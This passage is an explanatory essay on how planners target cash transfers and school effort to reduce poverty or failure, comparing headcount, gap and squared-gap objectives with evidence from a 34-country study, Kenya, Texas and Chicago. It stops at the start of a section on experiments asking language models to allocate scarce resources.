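The researchers wrote down their procedures in advance, so that they could not adjust the methods until the results looked good, for every country except Malawi, whose survey they used for experiments while designing the test. The estimated benefit of targeting in Malawi was among the lowest of any country, which suggests that the experiments did not inflate the results.

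### How the two planners learn

The gap planner's payments depend on quantiles of income, which a neural network learns by minimising the pinball loss. Suppose p, the fraction of similar households below the quantile, is 0.1. The network guesses a number for each household, and the loss is 0.1 for every dollar the guess is below true consumption and 0.9 for every dollar it is above. Raising the guess slightly reduces the loss by 0.1 per dollar for each household above the guess and adds 0.9 per dollar for each household below it. The two balance when nine households are above the guess for every one below, so the best guess is the income that a tenth of similar households fall below. The program repeats this for many values of p and keeps the value whose payments come closest to using up the budget.

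The rate planner's task is harder because it requires the density of incomes at every level for every combination of household facts. The researchers started with a smooth curve of all incomes in the country and trained the program to reshape it according to a household's facts. This method works poorly with long lists of facts, so they used a short one.

### The price of a 1 percent poverty rate

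The gap planner would need $211 billion a year, in 2023 dollars, to reduce the poverty rate to 1 percent in each of the 34 countries. The next table compares this with other ways of reaching the same rate, and with a universal income, which would leave nobody below the line. The last three amounts are calculated from the study's percentages.

| Policy | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Perfect information about every income | $52 billion |
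| Gap planner, any payment size | $211 billion |
| Gap planner, one payment size per country | about $293 billion |
| The same payment to everyone in a country | about $370 billion |
| A universal income of $2.15 a day | about $1,100 billion |

Restricting the planner to a single payment size adds 39 percent to the cost, because it can no longer give small sums to households that probably need little. Its plan still costs much less than paying everyone.

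The $211 billion is 4.0 times the reduction in the total shortfall, so about a quarter of the money reduces the shortfall. The rest goes to people who were not poor, or raises poor people's incomes beyond the line. The wasted share grows as the target poverty rate falls. Once every recipient's risk of still being poor is down to 2 percent, 98 cents of the next dollar shared among them goes to people already over the line. Getting the rate to zero would require something close to a universal income.

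The cost ranges from 1.3 to 14.7 times the total shortfall, depending on the country. The multiple tends to be low where most people are poor, because few payments can go to people who aren't, but targeting there also saves little compared with paying everyone the same amount. Where poverty is rare, the planner has to pay many households to reach the few that are poor, but it still spends far less than it would by paying everyone.

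The researchers estimate, by extending the estimates to the rest of the world, that reducing the global poverty rate to 1 percent would cost $304 billion a year, or 0.28 percent of world GDP. Using the World Bank's newer line of $3 a day would raise the cost for the 34 countries from $211 billion to $347 billion.

### Who receives what in Togo

The researchers use Togo as their main example because it ranks near the middle of the sample for how hard it is to target the poor. Its survey covered 6,171 households and recorded 160 usable facts about them. About 28 percent of people were poor. Reducing that to 1 percent would cost $1.5 billion a year, which is 18 percent of the country's GDP and nearly as much as its government collects in revenue.

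The gap planner pays every household except those whose facts reliably place them above the line. The amounts vary widely, but most are smaller than the payment that would bring the rate to 1 percent if everyone in Togo received it. The researchers think the few payments above $2 a day are probably not optimal, because almost nobody in the data needs that much to reach the line.

If the planner must give every recipient the same amount, the best choice is $1.59 a day. A person living on 70 cents would then reach $2.29, just over the line, while one living on $1.90 would reach $3.49.

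Plans with smaller goals send a much smaller share of their money to people who are not poor. For the least ambitious plans in Togo, that share is 20 percent or less, because the planner can start with the households most likely to be poor.

### Why the gap planner won on the poverty rate

As expected, a planner trained to reduce the gap reduces it more cheaply than one trained to reduce the rate. Across the 34 countries, the unrestricted gap planner also did somewhat better on the rate. In Togo, neither planner had a consistent advantage on the rate.

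If both planners knew the true spread of incomes behind every combination of facts, the rate planner would never end with a higher rate than the gap planner, because it could copy the gap planner's payments whenever they gave a lower rate. It did worse here because it had to estimate that spread from a survey.

Densities are harder to estimate than quantiles. To learn how many similar households live on between $1.50 and $1.51 a day, a program needs many households in that narrow band, and most surveys have few or none. A quantile depends on how many households fall on either side of a point, so every household helps to locate it. Errors in densities therefore shrink more slowly than errors in quantiles as surveys grow. The rate planner also relied on a purpose-built algorithm, while the gap planner could use standard neural networks, which handle hundreds of facts well.

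The researchers conclude that the difference lies mainly in how well the algorithms perform, rather than in the rate planner's shorter list of facts. When they gave the gap planner the same 20 facts as the rate planner, it did almost exactly as well as it had with the full list, and still reduced the rate more cheaply than the rate planner did.

With surveys and methods like these, an official who cares only about the poverty rate has no reason to train a planner on that rate. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* proves in theory that the gap planner also favours poorer groups, and here it did so without leaving a higher poverty rate than the planner trained on the rate.

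### Would better data reverse the result?

With larger surveys, the estimated densities would approach the true ones, and the rate planner would probably eventually do at least as well on its own score as the gap planner does. With facts that predict income more closely, it could do much better than the gap planner. These predictions are inferred from the theory, and the study did not test them.

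The extreme case is perfect information. For the earlier population, whose incomes run evenly from zero to the line, the study compares the headcount plan with an equitable one. The equitable plan reduces the rate at the lowest cost among plans that are weakly equitable and never change abruptly as the budget grows. It gives everyone below some cutoff the same payment, and everyone between the cutoff and the line exactly enough to reach the line. If a fraction s of the poor stay poor, the headcount plan costs (1 − s)² of the total shortfall and the equitable plan costs 1 − s² of it.

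| Share of the poor lifted to the line | Headcount plan | Equitable plan |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 6% | 44% |
| One half | 25% | 75% |
| Twelve thirteenths | 85% | 99% |

The last row matches the study's goal of cutting the poverty rate from 13 percent, its sample average, to 1 percent. There, the headcount plan costs only about a seventh less than the equitable plan, because both have to lift nearly everyone. For a programme that can lift only a quarter of the poor, the equitable plan costs seven times as much as the headcount plan.

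Something similar should hold when incomes remain uncertain. To reach a very low poverty rate, a planner has to raise most recipients' estimated incomes well above the line. In that range, if the errors are equal, both planners raise the lowest estimates first, so they would probably still perform similarly with better surveys. On a small budget, however, better data would probably let the rate planner reach a given headcount for less money by passing over the poorest. An agency with a small budget therefore could not rely on the 34-country result to justify minimising the gap, and would have to defend that choice by what it does for the people furthest below the line.

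### Minimising poverty and maximising welfare

A poverty score does not improve when a family just above the line gets help. The researchers therefore trained a third planner to maximise the average logarithm of consumption, a common measure of welfare. Under this measure, an extra dollar always adds to welfare, and it adds twice as much when it goes to someone with half the consumption.

With the same budget in each country, the gap planner scored 1 percent lower on this measure. The study describes this as 1 percent of the gain in welfare in one place and 1 percent of the level of welfare in another. The difference is small either way. If typical consumption were $5 a day, 1 percent of the level would be equivalent to cutting everyone's consumption by about 1.6 percent.

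The payments differed more than the scores. The welfare planner made more large payments, including some above $2.15 a day, which a planner that only reduces poverty would never make. The scores were close because the households most likely to be poor are also those where an extra dollar is expected to do the most good. The planners would diverge if they could identify families that are almost certainly just above the line, but the available facts apparently don't allow that.

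### What the cost estimates leave out

The narrow range around the $211 billion figure, from $207 billion to $215 billion, reflects only which households happened to be in the test data. Other uncertainties are larger. The surveys date from 2007 to 2024, and each planner was tested on households from the same survey it learned from. A real agency would use last year's survey to pay people this year, after some incomes had changed.

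The model leaves out changes in prices, as well as effects on work and local growth. The policy would cost 16 percent of GDP in the average country, compared with aid of about 7 percent of GDP in 2023. Foreign money on that scale could push up the exchange rate and make each dollar buy less locally. The total excludes the programme's running costs, which the researchers expect to be modest, and assumes that existing help for the same people is not cut to fund it.

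The study divides each household's consumption equally among its members, but Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) warn that household data may be a poor guide to how individuals live. A planner that lifts a household's consumption per person above the line may still leave some of its members below it.

### Ordinary proxy means tests

The researchers also tried an ordinary proxy means test. When they used the data to set its fixed payment, it did about as well as the gap planner with a single payment size, and better for the most ambitious poverty targets.

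Payments of the usual size could not reduce poverty very far at any budget. The researchers set the payment at a fifth of the average consumption of the poor, roughly what well-known programmes in Mexico and Pakistan have paid. Since the poor consume less than $2.15 a day, the payment is below 43 cents. Nobody living on less than $1.72 a day could reach the $2.15 poverty line with it, even if the programme paid everyone in the country. In this test, the size of the payment mattered far more than the choice between a proxy means test and a planner trained on the gap.

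Using data from nine African countries, *A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) found that the standard proxy means test helps to screen out the non-poor but also excludes many of the poor. Methods that focus on the lower end of the distribution, such as predicting a quantile instead of an average, generally did better.

Other methods in use may be worse than a proxy means test at finding poor households. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods in southern Bangladesh. These were a proxy means test based on 45 facts, a machine-learning model that used 1,578 statistics about each subscriber's mobile phone use, and community members' rankings of their neighbours. The proxy means test was clearly the most accurate, followed by the phone data and then the community rankings.

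But the questionnaire also cost more than the phone data. Aiken and colleagues found that phone data did more good per dollar when the budget was small relative to the number of households to screen, and estimated that this could apply to up to 30 percent of countries' social assistance programmes. The budgets in the 34-country study are very large relative to the number of households to screen. In Togo, a planner using satellite images instead of a questionnaire would save $16 million in screening costs but spend $272 million more on transfers.

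Using only people's region and whether they live in an urban or rural area raised the cost across the 34 countries by 45 percent. Household facts may be less useful to a smaller programme. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a theoretical model by Shirali and colleagues in which targeting individuals beats targeting whole units, such as neighbourhoods, only when the budget is high and inequality between units is low.

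### Better predictions or more places?

Yamin notes that most efforts to improve targeting have gone into better predictions. An agency could instead spend the money on helping more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares the two options by the share of the worst-off that a programme finds when it screens the people with the lowest predictions.

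In their basic model, incomes and prediction errors follow bell curves, so the accuracy of the predictions depends on one number, the share of income variation the predictions explain. The next table applies their formula to a programme looking for the worst-off fifth of a population.

| Variation explained | People screened | Worst-off fifth found |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 20% | 35% |
| 20% | 20% | 41% |
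| 30% | 20% | 46% |
| 48% | 20% | 56% |
| 20% | 30% | 54% |

In Yamin's simulations, the facts explained 12 percent of the variation in Ethiopia and 48 percent in Nigeria. Even at 48 percent, a programme with exactly enough places for everyone in need would miss 44 percent of them and give their places to others.

Starting from the second row, explaining another 10 percent of the variation finds about 6 percent more of the worst-off fifth, while screening another 10 percent of the population finds about 14 percent more. The agency should therefore add places unless they cost more than about 2.4 times as much as the better predictions. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call this figure the prediction-access ratio. They show that for small improvements the ratio is at least 1 under fairly ordinary conditions: the predictions explain between 15 and 85 percent of the variation, people in need make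 up between 3 and 50 percent of the population, and the programme has no more places than there are people in need. Better predictions matter most when the existing ones explain almost nothing, or when they are nearly perfect and the number of places matches the number of people in need.

German employment records gave similar results. The researchers trained a model on people who lost their jobs in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on people who lost theirs in 2015. It explained 15 percent of the variation in how long they stayed unemployed. About 15 percent of the unemployment spells lasted more than a year. Screening a tenth of jobseekers found 28 percent of these long spells, and screening a quarter found 56 percent. To find three quarters of them, the agency would need to screen about 40 percent of jobseekers. A decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper found only 1 to 8 percent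 fewer than the full model.

Like the headcount, this score counts everyone in the target group equally, however badly off they are. Giving more weight to the poorest can reverse the advice. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) simulated a cash programme using data on 4,694 Ethiopian households. Surveying a household cost $13 and paying one cost $100. At the start, the programme had surveyed 20 percent of households and could pay 5 percent.

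They first counted the poor households that the programme reached. Increasing the number of payments improved this score much more than a similar increase in the number of surveys, but cost about eight times as much. The larger gain offset the higher cost, so the programme was already dividing its money well and should have expanded both together as its budget grew.

They then switched to a welfare score in which an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a household with half the consumption. Under this score, the same programme had too few surveys. It could have done more good with the same budget by making fewer payments and using the savings to find out who was poorest. Much of any initial budget should have gone to data collection.

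## What changes when help works unevenly or people can fall back below the line?

The plans so far assume that a dollar raises any recipient's level by a dollar. But an hour of tutoring or job training can help some people far more than others. Even with cash, some families can invest a grant and live better for years, while others spend it and are soon back where they started.

When the same amount of help does more for some people than for others, a gap planner can ignore the deeply deprived just as a headcount planner does, and a planner that always helps the worst off can spend its whole budget and achieve almost no improvement. A planner that counts the families who will eventually run out of money, instead of those below a line today, often has reason to start with the poorest.

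### Three priority rules

Suppose each dollar raises person i's level by k, which differs from person to person, and let s be the person's shortfall.

Under the headcount, bringing someone to the line costs s/k, their shortfall divided by the return on each unit spent. The planner starts with the person who costs least to bring to the line, so it helps someone 40 below the line with a return of 2 (cost 20) before someone 30 below it with a return of 1 (cost 30).

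Under the gap objective, a dollar given to someone reduces the total shortfall by that person's k. The planner fills the shortfall of the person with the highest k, then moves to the next highest. This order doesn't depend on how far anyone is below the line. When returns were equal, many plans tied, but any difference in returns breaks the tie.

Under the squared gap, a dollar reduces s² by about 2ks. The 2 is the same for everyone, so the planner ranks people by k × s and updates s as the money arrives. If the budget runs out before every shortfall is closed, all recipients end with the same value of k × s. Recipients with equal returns therefore end at the same level, while a recipient whose return is half as large as another's ends with twice the shortfall.

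### Cora and Dan

Cora is 10 below the line and has a return of 1. Dan is 60 below it and has a return of 0.5. The planner has 10 to spend.

| Plan | Cora's shortfall | Dan's shortfall | People below the line | Total shortfall | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 10 | 60 | 2 | 70 | 3,700 |
| All 10 to Cora | 0 | 60 | 1 | 60 | 3,600 |
| All 10 to Dan | 10 | 55 | 2 | 65 | 3,125 |

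The headcount and gap planners both give the whole budget to Cora. The squared-gap planner gives it all to Dan, because k × s starts at 30 for him and 10 for her, and his value is still 27.5 after he receives all the money.

If Dan's return is only 0.01, his k × s falls to 0.6, so the squared-gap planner helps Cora first. It gives her about 9.4, which leaves her 0.6 short, and gives Dan the last 0.6. A planner that only helps the worst off still gives Dan all 10, which reduces his shortfall from 60 to 59.9, even though the same money could have ended Cora's poverty.

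With equal returns, every power above one led to the same plan. Here the power determines how much waste the planner will accept to help Dan. His shortfall is six times Cora's, so with a power of α, reducing his by one unit is worth as much as reducing hers by 6^(α − 1) units.

| Power | Planner starts with Dan if his return is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.028 |
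| 4 | 0.0046 |

With a power of 4 and a return of 0.01, the planner spends all 10 on Dan, who gains 0.1. The planner that only helps the worst off does the same. Someone who chooses a high power to protect the poorest should therefore first check how well the programme works for the poorest.

The gap planner has the opposite weakness, and even a small difference in returns can reveal it. In the village of ten, suppose a dollar adds only 90 cents to the incomes of the two poorest people, at 20 and 40, and a full dollar to everyone else's. The other four poor villagers' shortfalls total 75, exactly the budget. The gap planner fills those four shortfalls and gives the two poorest nothing, which is the same as the headcount plan. The squared-gap planner barely changes its payments. It gives the three poorest 46.0, 23.8 and 5.2, compared with 45, 25 and 5 when returns are equal.

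### Cash grants in Kenya

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) measured the trade-off between need and returns in a programme by the charity GiveDirectly in western Kenya. The study covered 653 villages, some of which were randomly selected to take part. In those villages, the programme offered every household with a thatched roof about $1,000 in three instalments, or roughly 75 percent of a household's average yearly spending. Surveys followed 9 to 31 months after the scheduled start.

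For each of 4,749 eligible households, the researchers predicted how much it would consume per person without the money and how much the money would raise its total consumption. They used a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, and gave it 16 facts of the kind found in proxy means tests, such as household size and whether the family owned livestock. Each household's predictions came from a model trained on other households, so its own results could not influence how the researchers classified it.

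They then compared the half of households they predicted to be most deprived with the half they predicted would gain most. Only about a quarter of the most deprived half were also in the high-gain half. In dollars adjusted for local prices, the most deprived half consumed $503 per person a year without the transfer, and the high-gain half consumed $911. The transfer raised yearly consumption by $247 per household in the most deprived half and by $405 in the high-gain half, which is 64 percent more.

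The size of this difference is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval running from $268 in favour of the high-gain half to $31 in favour of the most deprived half. A separate test rejected the hypothesis that the transfer had the same effect on every household's consumption, but did not reject it for assets or income. On an index of food security, based on questions such as how often people skipped meals, the most deprived half gained about as much as the high-gain half.

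Household size was the strongest predictor of both need and gains. The high-gain households averaged about six members and the most deprived about three, but every household received the same amount. Dividing the average gains of $405 and $247 by these sizes gives about $67 per member in the high-gain half and $83 in the most deprived half. A gap planner adds up gains across people, so it would still count the $405 as more than the $247, as long as all the members were far enough below the line.

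Ranking households by their gains would also move money away from widows. Widows were 36 percent of the survey respondents in the most deprived half, but 12 percent in the high-gain half. Haushofer and colleagues warn that this targeting may deepen existing inequalities, and suggest that groups such as widows may need longer or different help.

In the study, published in the *American Economic Review*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) concluded that targeting deprivation alone was unattractive unless the planner's preferences were "extremely redistributive". They had a planner choose half of the households to maximise a welfare score, and varied how quickly the value of an extra dollar fell as consumption rose. The first column of the next table expresses this preference as the value of a dollar to someone consuming $503 a year, relative to its value to someone consuming $911.

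| Relative value of a dollar | Share of the most deprived half chosen | Share of the high-gain half chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 21 | 91% | 35% |
| 455 | 96% | 29% |

The second row corresponds to attitudes to risk measured in a Nairobi laboratory. Under the logarithmic welfare measure used in the 34-country study, the relative value would be about 1.8. A planner with preferences like these would choose some poor households and some households that gain a lot.

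Unlike these welfare scores, a poverty score doesn't count gains above the line. The extreme poverty line was about $800 a year in these prices, and the high-gain half averaged $911 per person even without the transfer. A planner using the gap or the squared gap at that line would therefore ignore many of the gains that made those households attractive. The Kenyan results are a good reason to consider returns, but they don't show that a planner concerned only with extreme poverty should pass over the most deprived.

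### Estimating who benefits

To use returns at all, the planner has to estimate k for each person, which usually requires a large randomised trial.

Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used data from five such trials. The trials tested grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, small school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery. For each trial, they compared helping the people predicted to have the worst outcomes with helping those predicted to benefit most.

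In most of the trials, people with worse predicted outcomes benefited more on average, the opposite of the pattern for consumption in Kenya. But people with similar predicted outcomes varied widely in how much they benefited. When the model could predict benefits accurately, choosing people by benefit did substantially better than choosing those with the worst predicted outcomes. This usually held when the researchers gave extra weight to worse-off people, and when they deliberately biased the data by removing treated people who had done well and untreated people who had done badly.

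To get accurate predictions, however, Sharma and Wilder had to give the model part of the outcomes in advance, which no real planner can do. In most of the trials, the data normally available were not enough to predict individual benefits well. Their results therefore show what better data might achieve, and an agency could not expect the same improvement from the data it has now.

Poor estimates of k can also look convincing. When Haushofer and colleagues replaced their random forest with ordinary regression, the regression predicted that the group it selected would gain about $815 per household, but the actual gain was about $350. As with unusually low income readings, picking the highest estimates also picks many of the largest errors. A gap planner is especially vulnerable because it ranks people by k alone. If its estimates are mostly noise, it will choose people mostly by chance, while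 a squared-gap planner will still give weight to how poor they are.

### Families that can run out of money

All these scores use people's levels at one moment or their average over a fixed period. A family just above the line could still lose its home because of one medical bill. *Subsidy Allocations in the Presence of Income Shocks* (Abebe, Kleinberg and Weinberg, 2020) studies a planner that tries to prevent such losses.

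In the model, each family has some savings and a steady net income y, its earnings minus its regular expenses. Shocks, such as a repair bill or a late pay cheque, arrive at random at an average rate of β per month, and each reduces the family's savings by μ on average. If the savings ever fall below zero, the family is ruined.

If shocks cost more on average than the family's net income, ruin is certain sooner or later. Otherwise the family may escape it forever. For a family that starts with no savings, the chance of ruin has a simple formula:

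chance of ruin = βμ / y

The product βμ is the average monthly cost of shocks, so the chance of ruin is the share of net income that shocks consume on average. The formula does not depend on whether the shocks are many and small or few and large.

Now let the planner add x to the family's monthly income. The chance of ruin becomes βμ/(y + x), a convex curve that falls steeply at low incomes and flattens at higher ones. The next unit of income reduces the risk by about βμ/y², so doubling a family's income cuts the value of further help to a quarter. If shocks cost 50 a month on average, a family with a net income of 100 has a 50 percent chance of ruin and a family with 200 has a 25 percent chance. Giving 100 a month to the poorer family reduces the expected number of ruined families from 0.75 to 0.5, while giving it to the richer family reduces the number only to about 0.67.

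Like a headcount planner, this planner counts families on the wrong side of a threshold, but it favours poor families because even a small payment lowers their risk. If all families face the same average cost of shocks, the planner first raises the lowest incomes to the level of the next lowest, then raises those together, and so on.

That result depends on every family's income being above the average cost of its shocks. Suppose a family has a net income of 40 and loses an average of 50 a month to shocks. The first 10 of help doesn't reduce its risk, because ruin is certain until its income passes 50. With a monthly budget of 10, the planner would do better to help the family with an income of 100. With a budget of 30, it would give everything to the family with 40, whose chance of ruin would fall from 100 to 71 percent. So a tight budget can still lead this planner to pass over the worst-off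 families.

Flat stretches like this also make the best plan harder to compute. Abebe and colleagues prove that minimising a sum of curves of this general shape is NP-hard, which means that no known method always finds the exact answer quickly. But they also give a fast method that gets as close to the best plan as the planner wants.

### Why the order can reverse

When families face different shocks, changing the planner's objective can reverse the order in which it helps them. The next table shows three families without savings.

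| Net income | Average cost of shocks | Chance of ruin | Fall in risk from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.20 points |
| 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.15 points |
| 300 | 120 | 40% | 0.13 points |

A planner that minimises the expected number of ruined families starts with the family whose income is 100. If it instead minimises the highest risk any family faces, it starts with the family whose income is 300, because that family is in the most danger.

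A planner that uses the expected number does not always help the family with the lowest income first either. If the family with an income of 200 lost 100 a month to shocks instead of 60, one more unit would reduce its risk by 0.25 points, so the planner would help it before the family with an income of 100.

Abebe and colleagues prove that any two of the three ways to order families (by income, by risk, and by the fall in the expected number ruined) can be exact opposites. In the worst cases, the loss from using income or risk as a shortcut grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of families. But if the orders by income and by risk agree, the order that minimises the expected number ruined is the same. An agency could check whether those two orders agree on a list of families before deciding whether the choice of objective matters.

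Which families should get help first also depends on the form of help. For families that may have savings, Abebe and colleagues study shocks whose sizes follow an exponential distribution, where small shocks are common and large ones are rare. In that case, the best order for monthly payments favours families with lower incomes, everything else being equal, but not always those with lower savings. For one-off payments into savings, it favours families with lower savings, but not always those with lower incomes.

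Under the standard formula for this case, if a family has no savings and a chance of ruin p, the first unit of savings reduces that chance by p(1 − p)/μ. The reduction is largest when p is 50 percent. A family with a 90 percent chance of ruin gains about a third as much, because shocks will probably use up the money before the family can build a buffer. A planner with a single round of grants could therefore pass over the families most at risk, even though it would put them first if it could pay them every month.

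The model treats income as steady, so it doesn't handle a permanent job loss well, and it assumes families don't change their spending when they receive help. It also requires the planner to know each family's savings and the average cost of its shocks, which few agencies record.

### When one household's ruin causes another's

Shocks can also spread. Suppose a café owes a worker 100 in wages but has only 50, and the worker has no other money and owes 100 in rent. Giving 50 to the worker covers the rest of the rent, but the café still can't pay the wages in full. Giving the 50 to the café instead lets both pay everything they owe.

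In *Allocating Stimulus Checks in Times of Crisis*, Papachristou and Kleinberg (2021) studied this problem in networks of people and businesses that owe one another money. Anyone who cannot pay in full pays all their creditors the same fraction of what they owe, which may leave some of those creditors unable to pay their own debts. The planner can give each person or business either a cheque of a fixed size or nothing, as with many relief payments during the COVID-19 pandemic.

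Finding the best plan is NP-hard whether the planner maximises the total amount of debt paid or the number of people and businesses that can pay in full. Papachristou and Kleinberg give fast methods with guaranteed results for the total amount paid. One of these achieves at least roughly half of the best possible total if nobody owes more than half of their debts to others in the network. For the number who can pay in full, however, they prove that no fast method can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the best, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.

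This applies to the hardest cases, and a planner may do well on ordinary ones. But Papachristou and Kleinberg found that simply choosing recipients whose net worth falls below a threshold performs poorly, because it ignores who depends on whom.

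## Do schools and current AI systems allocate in this way?

A planner judged by how many people end up above a line should favour those just below it. Schools are the best place to check this, because American states have long judged them by how many pupils pass a test. Schools respond to these pass counts, but they don't always neglect their weakest pupils. Researchers have asked language models to divide scarce resources, though not with the goal of getting as many people as possible above a line.

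### How a pass rate divides a school's effort

Under No Child Left Behind, a 2001 US law, each school had to show that enough of its pupils were "proficient" in reading and maths. Subgroups such as poor pupils and pupils with special needs had to meet the target too. A school in a poor area that kept missing the target had to offer tutoring or let pupils transfer. Schools got no credit for moving a pupil closer to the pass mark or for improving one already above it. A school allocating teachers' time therefore had much the same incentives as a headcount planner allocating money.

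Education Next's *Accountability Incentives* quotes researcher Jennifer Booher-Jennings's account of a consultant who told teachers to sort their pupils by colour. Green was for pupils who were certain to pass, yellow for those who could pass with a little extra help, and red for those who had no chance that year. The consultant told teachers to focus on the yellow pupils because they would give "the biggest return on your investment".

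Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, analyse a school that divides its effort among pupils whose test scores are partly a matter of luck. In a simple version of this model, pupil i would score aᵢ on average without extra help, and extra effort raises that average by eᵢ points. The score on the day also contains a random error. The school chooses its efforts to maximise

V × (expected number of passes) − c(e₁) − c(e₂) − … − c(eₙ)

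where V is the value of one more pass to the school and c(e) is the cost of raising a pupil's average by e points. It keeps helping each pupil until

V × f(z − aᵢ − eᵢ) = c′(eᵢ).

Here z is the pass mark and f is the density of the errors, so f(z − aᵢ − eᵢ) is how much one more point would raise the pupil's chance of passing. The right-hand side is the cost of that point. This is the same density rule as for estimated incomes, except that the school faces a rising cost of effort instead of a fixed budget.

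Suppose errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 10, a pass is worth 200, and raising a pupil's average by e points costs e²/2, so each point costs more than the last. The next table shows how many points the school adds to different pupils' averages.

| Average score without extra help | Points added if the pass mark is 100 | Points added if the pass mark is 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
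| 70 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 80 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 90 | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 110 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 120 | 0.9 | 3.3 |

The pupil at 60 gets practically nothing, while the pupil at 110 gets some help in case of a bad day. When the pass mark rises from 100 to 110, the school shifts its attention to higher-scoring pupils, and the pupil at 90 loses most of the extra help. A school scored on squared shortfalls would do most for the pupil at 60.

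Real schools differ from this model in two ways that matter for the evidence. First, teachers can't divide their work as finely as a ministry divides cash. A clearer lesson reaches everyone in the room, so a school that improves its lessons for pupils near the pass mark also helps the pupil at 60. Second, the school's rating has its own threshold. If a school needs 60 passes, one more matters a great deal when it expects 59 and hardly at all when it expects 80.

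### Which pupils gained

The Chicago results fit the model well. The city's schools introduced their own test-based reforms in 1996, and No Child Left Behind followed in 2002. Neal and Schanzenbach found that both produced notable gains in reading and maths among pupils in the middle of the achievement range, but not among the weakest. The strictness of the pass marks varied by grade and year, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their effort towards pupils near whichever mark applied.

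Reback (2008), in *Teaching to the rating*, tested the incentive using the records of individual pupils in Texas in the 1990s, when the state also rated schools by their pass rates. He calculated how much a school stood to gain in the short run from improving each pupil's expected performance. He found that pupils did better than expected when their own scores were particularly important for the school's rating. In maths, low achievers also did better than expected when many of their classmates' scores mattered, as they would if lessons improved for the whole class, but relatively high achievers showed no such gain.

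In reading, the schools' response was narrower. *Madame Secretary Demands Triage, Randy Reback Delivers* (Eduwonkette, 2008), a blogger's summary of the published paper, reports that schools focused on particular pupils' reading at the expense of those pupils' maths and everyone else's reading. All of these results are comparisons between pupils, so, as Reback pointed out, the system could have raised everyone's achievement, some more than others, or lowered it.

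*Accountability Incentives*, a study of a western state by the education researcher Matthew Springer, found no triage. Springer used three years of maths scores from a database covering 300,000 pupils, who took one test in the autumn and another in the spring. Within days of the autumn test, schools received a projection of each pupil's spring score, so they could easily have picked out those near the pass mark. But in schools that had missed their target the year before, the weakest pupils gained about 0.20 standard deviations, roughly twice as much as pupils on course to fall just short. Pupils already above the mark did not lose ground in those schools.

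To account for regression to the mean, Springer sorted pupils into 20 groups by their autumn score and compared each pupil's gain with the gains of others in the same group. This method would not detect neglect of the weakest pupils if every school in the state neglected them to the same degree. It can only show whether schools under pressure behaved differently from the rest, which it does clearly.

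### Why the studies disagree

The height of the pass mark probably explains part of the difference. *Accountability Pressure, Academic Standards, and Educational Triage* (Lauen and Gaddis, 2012) compares a state that sets its mark at the 5th percentile with one that sets it at the 65th. Few pupils fail in the first state, so schools have few to give up on, whereas many in the second fail by a wide margin. In Springer's state, between 53 and 90 percent of pupils passed maths, depending on the grade and year, so in some grades almost everyone who failed may have been close to passing.

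Lauen and Gaddis tested this idea in North Carolina, which made its standards much stricter, first in maths and then in reading. The share of pupils who were proficient fell from 89 to 64 percent in maths and from 88 to 59 percent in reading. Lauen and Gaddis used the records of about 500,000 pupils to measure how the effect of pressure changed when the standards rose. They counted a school as under pressure if it had missed its target the year before, and compared different years in the same school. The table gives the change in this effect for each group of pupils, in standard deviations, calculated from their estimates.

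| Pupils' earlier scores | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Well below grade level | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Near grade level | +0.22 | +0.07 |
| Well above grade level | +0.10 | 0.00 |

In maths, pupils near the mark gained the most, as the model predicts. Pressure raised low achievers' scores too, but by less. In reading, the difference between these two groups is too small to distinguish from chance. The low achievers, classed as "well below", include everyone at least half a standard deviation below grade level, so the group mixes pupils who might pass with a lot of help and pupils who had no chance. The effect on the very weakest could be worse than the group's average.

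A school that plans beyond the current year also has a reason to help pupils far below the mark, since someone that far behind at age 8 may pass at 10 if teachers start early. That reason disappears in a pupil's last year at the school. Consistent with this, Reback found that schools put fewer resources into their final grades in years when pupils in those grades mattered less for the rating.

The weakest pupils may also learn more from each extra hour. Springer inferred the schools' priorities from gains in scores and did not observe hours of teaching. If an hour of help adds twice as many points for a weak pupil as for one near the mark, giving both the same number of hours would produce the pattern he found. The weakest pupils could then even need the fewest hours to reach the mark, provided they aren't too far below it.

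Teachers also usually care about all their pupils. A law can change what a school reports without changing what its staff think they owe a struggling child. A program trained on the pass rate would lack this motive.

Researchers have found larger harms by following pupils beyond the next test. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s into adulthood. Schools at risk of being rated "Low Performing" raised their test scores, and their pupils were later more likely to finish a four-year degree and earned more at 25. But pressure to reach a higher rating had no overall benefit, and it substantially reduced the later education and earnings of the lowest-scoring pupils.

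The evidence therefore supports a weaker prediction than the theory does. Schools judged by passes shift effort towards the pupils whose passes count, but whether the weakest pupils lose out depends on the pass mark, how much teaching pupils share and which rating the school is trying to reach. When a planner gives cash to separate households, there is no shared lesson, so its spending has one less way to help the poorest by accident.

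### What researchers have asked language models to do

Three recent experiments asked language models to hand out something scarce or to judge how others had shared it.

| Experiment | The model's task | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
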